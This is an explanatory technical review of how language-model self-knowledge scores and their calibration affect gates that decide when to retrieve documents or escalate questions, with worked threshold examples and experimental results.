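# Do better-calibrated self-knowledge scores lead to better retrieval and escalation decisions?

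## What is a self-knowledge score, and how does it trigger retrieval or escalation?

A self-knowledge score is a number that estimates how likely a language model is to answer a given question correctly without help. A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it will answer almost any question fluently, whether or not the answer is right. Its closed-book answer is the one it gives from its own parameters, without reading any documents. A system built around the model can keep that answer or get help through retrieval or escalation. In retrieval, a search component fetches documents for the model to read before it answers. In escalation, the question goes to a stronger model or to a person.

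Help takes time and money, and it occasionally turns a right answer into a wrong one. Designers therefore use a gate, a rule that keeps the closed-book answer when the self-knowledge score is high enough and seeks help otherwise. Researchers usually judge the score by AUROC, which measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, and by calibration error, which measures how much it differs from observed accuracy. A score can improve on either measure without improving the gate's decisions.

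The current line of work took shape in 2022. In July, the Anthropic study *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) showed that language models can learn to predict which questions they will answer correctly. In December, *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen and colleagues, 2022) showed that a system that retrieves documents only for questions about obscure subjects can beat one that retrieves them every time.

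### How the scores are computed

The cheapest score is a by-product of writing the answer. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that make up the answer gives the probability of the whole answer, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(answer | question) = Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens)

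If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is their product, 0.36. Each additional token multiplies the total by a number below one, so long answers score low whether or not they are true. Many systems correct for this by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, which is equivalent to using the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here 0.71. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) notes that this correction works in practice but has little theory behind it. The correction assumes that uncertainty does not depend on length, but on trivia questions with short reference answers, a long reply may well be worse.

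Token entropy also accounts for the tokens that the model did not choose. At each position it is −Σ p log p over the whole vocabulary. It is near zero when one token has almost all the probability, and large when the probability is spread over many tokens. A position split 0.9 to 0.1 between two tokens has entropy 0.33, and an even split has 0.69. A system then has to combine the entropies at each position into one number for the answer. Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, test both the mean over positions (0.51 for the two positions above) and the maximum (0.69). The maximum is more sensitive to uncertainty about a single token, which matters when that token, such as a year, is the whole content of the answer. High entropy means low self-knowledge, so a gate should retrieve or escalate when the number is above a threshold, rather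 than below it.

Both methods mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about fact. If a model asked for the capital of France splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", only the wording is uncertain. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy to remove this uncertainty about wording. The system samples several answers to the same question, and a smaller model compares pairs of answers and groups two together if each implies the other. The system then adds up the probability in each group and computes the entropy over the groups. In their example, "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.33 when the two Paris answers are grouped into one meaning with probability 0.9.

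Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested the method on 30 combinations of model and task, sampling ten answers per question. Its AUROC averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy. The method detects arbitrary errors. When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, and the disagreement revealed the problem. If the model has learned a common misconception in training, the ten answers agree and the method misses the error. Answers can also differ when all of them are correct. On programming problems, Kadavath and colleagues found that plain answer entropy became a worse guide as models grew, because the larger models wrote many different programs that all worked.

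The most direct way to get a score is to ask the model. One method, stated confidence, is to prompt the model for a percentage, either with its answer or in a follow-up turn. This can be done with any model, including one available only through an interface that hides its probabilities. A related method, P(True), from Kadavath and colleagues, shows the model its own proposed answer and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". These probabilities were poorly calibrated without worked examples in the prompt. Adding examples helped. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped.

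The confidence percentages that models state tend to cluster near the top of the scale. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per mathematics question from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and confidence clustered near the top for wrong answers too. A model's internal activations may still contain the information that its stated confidence lacks. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear readout of these activations gives a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy, and that the direction it reads is almost perpendicular to the direction that encodes stated confidence.

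Trained predictors try to extract that internal information. The best known is P(IK), the probability that "I know", also from Kadavath and colleagues. They sampled 30 answers to each training question and graded them. A question with 20 right answers entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They attached a small output layer, called a value head, to the model and trained the two together with a cross-entropy loss to predict the label from the question alone. They also considered having the model write its confidence as a percentage, but early trials showed no major gain.

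On held-out trivia questions, P(IK) from the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 and was well calibrated. A predictor trained only on trivia did worse on a task of completing story passages, where its AUROC was 0.606 and its probabilities were consistently far too low. Adding that task and two others to the training data raised the AUROC to 0.853. A predictor could also do well by learning which questions are hard for every model, rather than how its own model performs. To test this, the researchers trained predictors for two models of the same size that had seen different training text. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only it got right and 0.408 on questions that only the other got right. The second model's average was similarly higher on the questions that only it got right. So some of the signal is specific to the model, though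 not much on these figures.

The scores differ in what a system must have access to and in how early they arrive:

| Score | Access required | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Answer log-probability | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | After one answer |
| Token entropy | Probabilities of all candidate tokens | After one answer |
| Semantic entropy | Several sampled answers | After all the samples |
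| Stated confidence | Text output only | With the answer or just after it |
| P(IK) | Model internals and labelled training questions | Before any answer |

Self-knowledge scores are not interchangeable, and no ranking of them has held up in every test. In the tests by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, semantic entropy beat both P(True), which scored 0.698, and a predictor trained on the model's internal states, which scored 0.687. For escalation from small models to large ones, Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, cite a benchmark of eight methods in which trained predictors and token-probability scores beat stated confidence. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) finds that stated confidence and token probability were about equally well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in English, but in African languages the calibration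 error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. Earlier comparisons contradict one another, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the result can reverse depending on how the comparison is measured, even when the answers are the same.

### How a question passes through a gate

A gate with threshold t keeps the closed-book answer if the score is at least t and triggers retrieval or escalation if it is lower. For example, Kadavath and colleagues' 52-billion-parameter model gave the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" a P(IK) score of 0.18. They did not use a gate, but one with a threshold of 0.8, which might be chosen where mistakes are serious, would trigger retrieval or escalation for this question.

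1. The score of 0.18 is below 0.8, so the system sets the closed-book answer aside and sends the question to a search component.
2. The search returns the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, and the system places it in front of the question. With the article there, P(IK) rises to 0.78.
3. That is still below 0.8, so the question and the article go to a larger model, and the system returns the larger model's answer.

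With a threshold of 0.5, the process would have ended at the second step, and the small model would have answered from the article. The operator picks the threshold, usually by trying several on questions with known answers.

The score means something different after retrieval, because the 0.18 was an estimate for the closed-book answer and the 0.78 is an estimate for an answer given with this particular article in view. Li, Zhou and colleagues warn in *Confidence as Control*, a survey of systems that act on such scores, that methods that work without retrieved text do not automatically work with it.

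Most working systems use either retrieval or escalation, and they differ in when they make the decision. FLARE, a retrieval method, decides during generation and runs a search when the next stretch of text contains low-probability tokens. Adaptive-RAG decides earlier, using a separate classifier to choose between no retrieval, one search and several based on the question. For escalation, Moslem and Kelleher distinguish routing, which picks a model based on the question alone, from cascading, which runs the small model first and calls a larger one only if the first answer looks poor. AutoMix is a cascade in which the small model checks its own answer, and the result helps determine whether to call a larger model. The timing limits which scores a system can use. A router runs before any answer is generated, so it can use a score like P(IK) but not the answer's log-probability.

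The gate that Mallen and colleagues built used the popularity of a question's subject rather than information from inside the model. They wrote 14,000 questions about people, places and works, and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. Popular subjects appear often in training text, so a model is more likely to have memorised facts about them. For the strongest model they tested, a version of GPT-3, popularity and correctness had a correlation of roughly 0.4. Their system retrieved a passage when popularity fell below a threshold, which they tuned separately for each type of question ("Who was the director of…", "What is the capital of…").

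The best version reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. It combined a search engine with a technique in which the model writes its own background passage. Smaller models gained much less because they had memorised so little that the tuned thresholds sent nearly every question to retrieval, which is almost the same as always retrieving. The team cautions that the result may not carry over to questions people naturally ask, since the test questions came from templates.

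### AUROC and calibration error

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a model answers four questions with scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and only the answer scored 0.7 is wrong. Two of the three right answers score higher than the wrong one, so AUROC is 2/3. It would be 1 if every right answer scored higher than every wrong one, and random scores would give 0.5 on average.

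Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. The analyst groups answers with similar scores into bins, finds the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The same scores and answers can therefore give a different ECE when the bins change. With all four answers in one bin, the average score and the accuracy are both 0.75, so ECE is 0. With two bins of two answers, ECE is 0.15. With one bin per answer, the gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, so ECE is 0.35.

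Using a single bin or one bin per question gives a poor measure of calibration. A single bin lets overconfidence on some questions cancel underconfidence on others, and one bin per question penalises every probability short of certainty, because each answer is either right or wrong. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, complain that published work rarely justifies its binning. An ECE reported without its binning is hard to compare with another.

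Either statistic can get worse while the other does not. If all four answers get a score of 0.75, ECE is 0 for any choice of bins, because identical scores always fall in the same bin. AUROC drops to 0.5, counting ties as half, because the scores no longer rank any answer above another. If the original scores are instead halved to 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, their order is the same, so AUROC is still 2/3. But the average score falls to 0.375 while accuracy stays at 0.75, so even the single-bin ECE rises from 0 to 0.375.

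Scores close to the constant score do occur in practice. When Wang and colleagues trained a model with a reward for good calibration, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its stated confidence among a few frequently used values until the average matched its accuracy. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that recalibration, which maps raw scores to probabilities using labelled data, cut the ECE of four models' stated confidence from between 0.16 and 0.27 to between 0.005 and 0.032. The AUROC before recalibration was only 0.53 to 0.60, and the paper treats that weakness as one that no recalibration can fix.

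Researchers do not agree on which statistic deserves more weight. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it doesn't measure whether answers given 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. Their argument is good when a person reads the score but weaker for a gate, because someone can tune the gate's threshold to the scores' scale. More broadly, they complain that developers publish neither statistic. They looked through public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found calibration results in none.

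### Coverage and the matched random baseline

Decisions made by applying a threshold to the score need their own measures. One is coverage, the share of questions that a system answers instead of declining or escalating. In the four-question example, a threshold of 0.75 keeps the first two answers, both of which are right, so coverage is 50% and accuracy is 100%. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 adds the wrong answer, which raises coverage to 75% but reduces accuracy on the answered questions to 67%. Accuracy therefore means little for a system that can decline questions unless its coverage is also reported. To account for this, Farquhar and colleagues plot accuracy on the remaining questions as the system rejects more of them, and report the area under the curve.

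If a gate seeks help instead of declining to answer, and help is useful on average, seeking help more often raises accuracy even when the gate picks questions no better than chance. Comparing the gate with a matched random baseline, which seeks help equally often but picks questions at random, shows whether the gate's choices improve accuracy.

In figures from Mallen and colleagues, their GPT-3 model answered 24% of questions correctly both with and without a retrieved passage, 17% only with the passage, 10% only without it, and 49% neither way. Its accuracy is therefore 34% without retrieval and 41% with retrieval on every question. Retrieving for a random half of the questions should give 37.5%, midway between the two. If a gate retrieved for half the questions and also reached 37.5%, it would beat the model without retrieval, but its self-knowledge score would have contributed nothing.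 If it reached 40%, only 2.5 of the 6 points gained over the model without retrieval would come from choosing well which questions to retrieve for.

### Judging the score and judging the decisions

Intrinsic evaluation tests the self-knowledge score. It computes AUROC, ECE and similar statistics from the model's scores and its graded closed-book answers to a set of questions, so it doesn't require retrieval or a second model. Downstream evaluation tests the decisions by running the whole system, including the gate and the retrieval or second model it triggers. It reports how many final answers are right, how often the system sought help and how much that help cost.

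Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared 35 methods of deciding when to retrieve. They measured self-knowledge separately from final accuracy because accuracy also depends on things outside the score, such as the choice of search component and the model's text generation settings. Escalation has the same problem. Routers are usually evaluated by averaging accuracy over a range of budgets, and Moslem and Kelleher report the criticism that a high average may reflect the strength of the large model more than how well the router chooses when to call it.

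Intrinsic evaluation leaves out help, so its results don't depend on the quality of that help, but it also can't show whether help would have changed the answer. In the experiments by Mallen and colleagues, page views would separate the model's right closed-book answers from its wrong ones equally well whichever search component the system used. The accuracy of the whole system did depend on that component. Of the two they tried, one gave better results over the whole question set and the other did better on the most obscure subjects.

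## When can recalibrating a score change a decision?

Recalibration changes a gate's decision only when it moves a question's score across the threshold. How often that happens depends mainly on how the operator chose the threshold. The scores have to be accurate probabilities if the operator calculated the threshold from costs, but they only have to put the questions in the right order if the operator found it by trying several values on labelled questions.

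### The best threshold when costs are known

Count a right answer as worth 1 and a wrong one as worth 0, and measure the cost of help, c, in the same units. Suppose that help gives a right answer with probability r, whatever the question. If the closed-book answer is right with probability p, keeping it is worth p on average, and getting help is worth r − c. The gate should therefore keep the answer when

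p > r − c

so the best threshold is t = r − c. If p equals t, the two choices are equally good.

Suppose help succeeds 85% of the time and costs 0.15 per question, where a right answer is worth 1. Help is then worth 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, so the gate keeps answers that score above 0.70. If a model gives some questions a raw score of 0.80 but gets only half of them right, the gate keeps answers worth 0.50 on average, and the operator loses 0.20 per question. Recalibration lowers the score to 0.50, so the gate gets help instead. Underconfidence can cause the same loss. If answers with a score of 0.60 are right 90% of the time, the gate replaces answers worth 0.90 with help worth 0.70.

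A score can also be badly wrong without making the decision worse, as long as it falls on the same side of t as the true probability. If answers scored 0.95 are right 75% of the time, the gap is 0.20, but a gate with t below 0.75 correctly keeps them on either number. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a similar example: with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. Calibration error still counts such gaps because it averages over the whole scale.

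If each wrong answer does harm w in addition to the loss of a right answer, the same comparison gives t = r − c/(1 + w). With w = 2, the threshold in the example rises from 0.70 to 0.80, so the operator should get help on more questions.

### Chow's rule and selective classification

The rule comes from early work on pattern recognition, where a machine could refuse to classify an input and leave it to a person. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for refusing. If the penalty is 1 for an error and ε for a refusal, the machine should refuse whenever its probability of being right is below 1 − ε. Getting help counts as a refusal, and its ε is the penalty for using the help plus the chance that the help fails. In the example above, ε is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30, so the threshold is again 0.70.

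*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) traces the idea to Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 and calls it selective classification. A selective classifier combines a classifier with a selection function that accepts or rejects each input. Its risk is the average loss on the inputs it accepts, and it aims to lower that risk by giving up some coverage. A gate does the same with closed-book answers, except that the questions it rejects are still answered by other means. The formula t = r − c accounts for those answers by giving every rejected question the same value. This is a strong assumption, because questions that are hard for one model are often hard for its helper too.

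Chow assumed that the probabilities were known exactly. In practice they are estimates, and the costs can be just as uncertain. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of setting a cost for disengaging a car's autopilot. Their method needs no costs. The operator chooses a target error rate, and the method sorts labelled examples by score and searches for a threshold that meets the target with high probability. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with a target of 1%, the network classified 78.6% of held-out images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it classified 96.0% and got 4.86% of those wrong. The score was the network's largest output probability. Other researchers had objected to treating it as a probability, but Geifman and El-Yaniv used it only to rank the images.

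Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) show in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that an operator who sets a cost for rejecting, a maximum risk or a minimum coverage ends up with the same kind of rule: accept an input if its expected loss is below a threshold and reject it if the loss is above. Any score that puts the inputs in the same order as expected loss will also work, provided that the operator adjusts the threshold to match. A stated cost gives the threshold on expected loss directly, but with a target for risk or coverage the threshold also depends on the mix of easy and hard inputs, so in practice the operator tunes it on data.

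### Why recalibration does nothing to a tuned threshold

Let φ be a recalibration map that preserves order, so that a higher raw score always becomes a higher recalibrated score. Then

s ≥ t exactly when φ(s) ≥ φ(t)

and a gate with threshold t on the raw scores makes the same decisions as a gate with threshold φ(t) on the recalibrated ones. Any set of questions that one gate can select, the other can select too.

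The example below has five groups of questions of equal size, and help is again worth 0.70 per question. Recalibration replaces each group's raw score with the share of its answers that are correct.

| Raw score | Share right (recalibrated score) | Raw score, threshold 0.70 | Recalibrated score, threshold 0.70 | Raw score, tuned threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
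| 0.90 | 0.75 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | Keep | Help | Help |
| 0.65 | 0.30 | Help | Help | Help |
| 0.55 | 0.15 | Help | Help | Help |
| Average value | | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Recalibration cuts the calibration error from 0.25 to 0 and, with the threshold fixed at 0.70, raises the average value from 0.71 to 0.75. But an operator with labelled data could have reached the same value by tuning the threshold on the raw scores. Keeping only the top group gives 0.74, keeping the top two gives 0.75, and keeping the top three gives 0.71, so the operator would have chosen a threshold between 0.80 and 0.90. That threshold already gives the best decisions available from this score, and recalibrating the score afterwards changes none of them.

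The same is true if the operator fixes the share of questions that get help, for instance because human experts can handle only so many. If the experts get 60% of the questions, they get the three lowest-scoring groups on either scale.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, argue that for selective classifiers in general, recalibrating scores without changing their order leaves the accepted set unchanged at any given coverage. This follows logically, so experiments can only check that the software behaves accordingly. Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, found no difference in the ranks for four families of language model, and Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, found identical decisions in all 50 cases they checked.

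How the threshold is tuned matters a little. Dong and colleagues took their candidate thresholds from quantiles of the scores, so the thresholds move with the scores when recalibration stretches the scale. An operator who tries only 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 0.9 may get a different result. If all the raw scores lie between 0.91 and 0.99, every answer passes all nine thresholds. Recalibration could fix this by spreading out the scores, but the operator could also fix it by trying more closely spaced thresholds.

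*UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) considers gates that use a single uncertainty score to decide which queries to send from a small model to a large one. Kotte proves that if the score is a calibrated error probability, a threshold on it reaches a given accuracy at the lowest cost. The proof assumes that the large model is equally accurate whichever queries the gate escalates. This was nearly true in his data, where the large model's F1 (a measure of accuracy) was 0.928 on the escalated queries and 0.932 on all queries. He concludes that engineering effort should go into calibration rather than threshold tuning.

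The proof does not support that conclusion. Kotte recalibrates with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to labelled data, and then picks the threshold on a validation set. Every threshold on the recalibrated score corresponds to some threshold on the raw one. Another gate in his experiment used the same raw score but set its threshold by a different method. At about the same accuracy, it cost 2.18 per query, compared with 2.08 for the recalibrated gate, where 1 is the cost of the small model. Since both gates rank the queries the same way, the difference can only come from where each method put the threshold.

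Tuning can also fail, because a threshold may look good by luck when there are few labelled questions. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) guards against this by accepting a threshold only if every stricter threshold also meets the target error rate on the labelled set. Still, tuning makes up for a good deal of error in the probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) cites comparisons on real data in which thresholds chosen to minimise the total cost did better than Chow's rule, which depends on exact probabilities.

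### When recalibration does matter

Recalibration most clearly changes decisions when the operator calculates a threshold from costs and has no data to tune it on. This situation is realistic because recalibration requires graded closed-book answers, while tuning a gate for value also requires the results of help on those questions, which the operator may not have when the help is new. Suppose the operator of the five-group system replaces its usual help with a human expert who is right 98% of the time and costs 0.40. The threshold becomes 0.58. With the raw scores, the system answers four of the five groups without help, and the average value is 0.61. With the recalibrated scores, it answers only two groups without help, and the average value rises to 0.68.

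Recalibration can also matter when a system compares the scores of two models. Suppose a router gives each question to whichever model has the higher score. On one set of questions, model A has a score of 0.90 and gets 60% right, while model B has a score of 0.75 and gets 75% right. The router picks A, so its accuracy is 15 percentage points lower than if it had picked B. Recalibrating each model separately keeps the order of each model's own scores but puts B's score above A's on these questions, so the router switches to B. The operator could get the same result here by subtracting a tuned constant from A's scores, but that would not work if A were overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others.

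A similar problem arises within one model when a single threshold covers groups of questions with different miscalibration. Suppose half the questions are about history, where answers score 0.80 and 85% are right, and half are about medicine, where answers score 0.85 and 55% are right. Help is again worth 0.70. The best policy keeps the history answers and gets help with medicine, for an average value of 0.775. No threshold on the raw score can do this, because any threshold low enough to keep history also keeps medicine. Keeping every answer averages 0.70, as does getting help with every question, and a threshold between the two scores keeps only the medicine answers, for an average of 0.625. Recalibrating each group separately changes the scores to 0.85 for history and 0.55 for medicine, so the ordinary threshold of 0.70 then gives the best policy.

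The operator can get the same result by leaving the scores alone and using a separate threshold for each group. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, proposed this for classifiers whose probability estimates are too high for some classes and too low for others. They tested it on 10,944 pixels from optical and radar images of farmland, divided into five classes. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one at every rejection rate they tried, up to 20%. However, they set the thresholds on the same test data they used to measure accuracy. Five thresholds can fit chance patterns in that data more closely than one can, so the experiment probably overstates the gain.

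The cost of help may also differ between questions. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes Chow's rule with a cost that depends on the input. With the same change, the gate's threshold becomes r − c(x), where c(x) is the cost of help with question x. Suppose help is right 85% of the time for two questions. The first needs a specialist who costs 0.35, so its threshold is 0.50. The second needs a quick search that costs 0.05, so its threshold is 0.80. If the model's chances of being right are 0.60 and 0.75, the gate should keep the first answer and get help with the second. A single threshold on the score cannot produce both decisions, because the second answer is more likely to be right. If the raw score for the second question is 0.90, the gate will keep that answer even with the correct threshold, and the answer is worth 0.75 when help would have been worth 0.80.

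If costs change after deployment, a tuned threshold goes out of date. In the five-group example, suppose the cost of help rises from 0.15 to 0.45, so that help is worth only 0.40. With recalibrated scores, the operator can move the threshold to 0.40, and the average value is 0.59. With raw scores, the average value is 0.57 if the threshold stays at its tuned setting of 0.85. It falls to 0.52 if the operator moves the threshold to 0.40, following the formula, because the gate then keeps every answer. The right raw threshold is now somewhere between 0.65 and 0.80, but the operator can't work it out from the new cost alone. An operator who still has the labelled questions and the results of help can tune again.

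A change in price affects the threshold only when the operator is weighing cost against accuracy. Kotte had set his threshold to reach a fixed accuracy. When he recalculated his results with a large model that cost ten times as much as the small one, instead of three times, the threshold did not move, because the cheapest way to reach that accuracy was the same at either price.

### Ties, temperature scaling and extra information

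Some recalibration methods do not preserve order exactly. Histogram binning divides the scores into ranges and gives every question in a range the same probability, which creates ties. If it merges the 0.90 and 0.80 groups in the table, both get a score of 0.625, the average of 0.75 and 0.50. The calibration error is still 0. But with a threshold of 0.70, the gate now gets help with both groups, and the average value is 0.74 rather than 0.75. If the operator wants to keep exactly 40% of the answers, the gate has to pick half of the merged group at random, and the average value drops to 0.725. For this reason, Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning for selective classification, and they cite experiments in which it consistently lowered AUROC.

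Ties do no harm when the tied questions have the same chance of a right answer, since it then doesn't matter which of them get help. Isotonic regression also creates ties, but only where accuracy in the labelled data did not rise with the score, so the order it discards is usually of little use.

Temperature scaling, the most widely used recalibration method, preserves the order of answers if the operator applies it to the finished score. Usually, though, it divides the model's logits, the numbers that the model turns into probabilities, by a constant T. Each answer's new score then also depends on the probabilities of the alternatives, so the order can change. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer to question A a probability of 0.69 and a single alternative 0.31. For question B, it gives its chosen answer 0.82 and three alternatives 0.06 each. With T = 2, the 0.69 becomes 0.60 and the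 0.82 becomes 0.55, so A now ranks above B. A gate that keeps only the higher-scoring answer would now keep the answer to A instead of the answer to B.

When recalibration changes the order of the scores, there is no general reason to expect the new order to be better. Lee and colleagues rescaled the token probabilities of short answers from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using temperatures of 0.5, 2 and 5. The correlation between the old and new rankings ranged from 0.65 to 0.97, where 1 means the same order, so some of the changes were large. Of the thirteen combinations of model and data, AUROC improved in none at a temperature of 0.5, five at 2 and four at 5. This was a hard test, because the models answered very few of the questions correctly without retrieval. For image classifiers, Rabanser and Papernot report small improvements from temperature scaling.

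A map can also change the order of answers by using information other than the score. Suppose that a model's answers with a score of 0.80 are right 95% of the time for popular subjects and 65% of the time for obscure ones, with equal numbers of each, so that 80% are right overall. With a threshold of 0.70, the gate keeps them all. A map that also uses the subject's popularity would score the two groups 0.95 and 0.65, and the gate would get help with the obscure ones. The average value would rise from 0.80 to 0.825. The calibration error would stay at 0, so it doesn't reflect the improvement. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) also starts from the observation that predictions with equal calibrated confidence can differ in their risk of error, and re-ranks them accordingly.

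A map of this kind is in effect a new score, even if researchers call it calibration. This may partly explain why, as Rabanser and Papernot found, one earlier study concluded that calibration can make a classifier worse at deciding when to abstain and another concluded that it helps. In their own experiments on three image classifiers, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of all three but barely improved their choice of which predictions to accept. Of the methods they compared, averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks improved that choice the most, because it changed the order of the predictions. They also describe a way to test whether a better order is possible, by training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes and checking whether it does so more accurately than the existing score.

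## What do experiments that recalibrate the score find?

The experiments agree with the theory that recalibrating a score changes many decisions if the operator keeps the same threshold, and very few if the operator retunes it. They also show that the changed decisions are not always better. In the most tightly controlled experiment, recalibration made the answers the system returned much more accurate, but on one of two datasets the system gave fewer right answers overall.

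### With the threshold held fixed

In *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, Chhikara (2026) recorded what a model would answer at every stage of a search, then replayed the records through different gates. Every gate received the same answers and evidence, so any difference in results comes from the score.

For each question, Chhikara prepared a fixed series of three retrievals that mixed the passages needed for the answer with distractors on similar subjects. Each model gave a short answer and stated its confidence before any retrieval and after each one, and another model graded the answers. He then fitted an isotonic map for each model to its pre-retrieval answers on 4,910 questions, and replayed 2,457 other questions with both the raw and the recalibrated confidence.

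The gate returned an answer if its score was at least 0.7 and otherwise retrieved again, up to three times. If the score was still below 0.7 after that, the system withheld the answer, either abstaining or marking the question for escalation. The questions came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two datasets whose questions require combining facts from several passages. In the table, overall accuracy is the share of all questions that the system answered correctly, and each arrow runs from raw to recalibrated confidence.

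| Dataset and model | Accuracy of returned answers (%) | Coverage (%) | Overall accuracy (%) | Retrievals per question | Overall accuracy with three retrievals every time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Mistral Small 4 | 42.1 → 83.1 | 100.0 → 55.7 | 42.1 → 46.3 | 0.07 → 2.44 | 83.0 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-OSS-120B | 70.9 → 89.0 | 99.6 → 88.5 | 70.7 → 78.7 | 0.44 → 1.43 | 89.3 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-235B | 60.9 → 79.9 | 99.9 → 95.0 | 60.9 → 75.9 | 0.42 → 1.40 | 87.5 |
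| MuSiQue, Mistral Small 4 | 15.9 → 45.5 | 99.7 → 7.3 | 15.9 → 3.3 | 0.26 → 2.92 | 54.9 |
| MuSiQue, GPT-OSS-120B | 49.9 → 80.3 | 91.4 → 36.0 | 45.6 → 28.9 | 1.16 → 2.59 | 61.7 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3-235B | 43.7 → 59.5 | 95.4 → 65.3 | 41.7 → 38.8 | 1.10 → 2.14 | 60.3 |

Recalibration raised the accuracy of returned answers in all six cases, by 15.8 to 41.0 percentage points. It also lowered coverage in all six, by 4.9 to 92.4 points, and added 0.98 to 2.66 retrievals per question. Overall accuracy rose by 4.2 to 15.0 points on HotpotQA and fell by 2.9 to 16.7 points on MuSiQue.

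An operator could have produced all of these changes without recalibrating. Chhikara applied one order-preserving map per model at every stage, so a threshold of 0.7 on the recalibrated scores gives the same decisions as a higher threshold on the raw scores, above 0.9 for Mistral. He kept the threshold at 0.7 to test whether it meant the same thing on both scales, and he does not claim that recalibration improved the ranking of the answers.

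The gains on HotpotQA look smaller after accounting for the extra retrievals. Qwen's recalibrated gate reached 75.9% with 1.40 retrievals per question, while retrieving once for every question gave 71.1%. A policy that retrieved three times for a random fifth of questions and once for the rest would also average 1.40 retrievals and reach about 74.4%. The recalibrated gate beats this matched random baseline by only 1.5 points. For GPT-OSS, the recalibrated gate falls about 2 points short of its matched random baseline, while the raw gate, which retrieves far less, beats its own baseline by about 7 points.

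Always retrieving three times gave the highest overall accuracy in every case, but the experiment's design favours that policy. Chhikara alternated needed passages with distractors, then assigned them in turn to three batches. When a question has two needed passages, as is usual in HotpotQA, one goes in the first batch and the other in the third, leaving only distractors in the second. This explains why two retrievals did no better than one on HotpotQA, while the third added 12 to 17 points. A real search component might not find the missing passage on the third attempt.

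The losses on MuSiQue depend heavily on how Chhikara scored withheld answers. They earned no credit, and the system never carried out the escalations. If a helper had answered every withheld question, the recalibrated gate would have matched the raw gate's overall accuracy with 14% of those answers correct for Mistral, 30% for GPT-OSS and 10% for Qwen. A stronger model might well exceed these rates, although its cost would also matter. The result therefore shows that recalibration is harmful when declining to answer is as bad as answering wrongly, but most gates aren't built for that situation.

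The system also withheld many right answers. Mistral's stored answers to MuSiQue questions were right 54.9% of the time after three retrievals, but the recalibrated gate returned answers to only 7.3% of the questions. The system had retrieved three times for each of the remaining questions, so it withheld a right answer to at least 47% of all questions.

One cause was that Chhikara had fitted the map to answers given without evidence, and retrieval changed the relation between confidence and accuracy. Before retrieval, the map cut the calibration error from 0.26–0.44 to 0.02–0.03. It still reduced the error after one and two retrievals. After three, it raised the error for all three models, from 0.15 to 0.23 for Mistral, from 0.06 to 0.08 for GPT-OSS and from 0.13 to 0.15 for Qwen.

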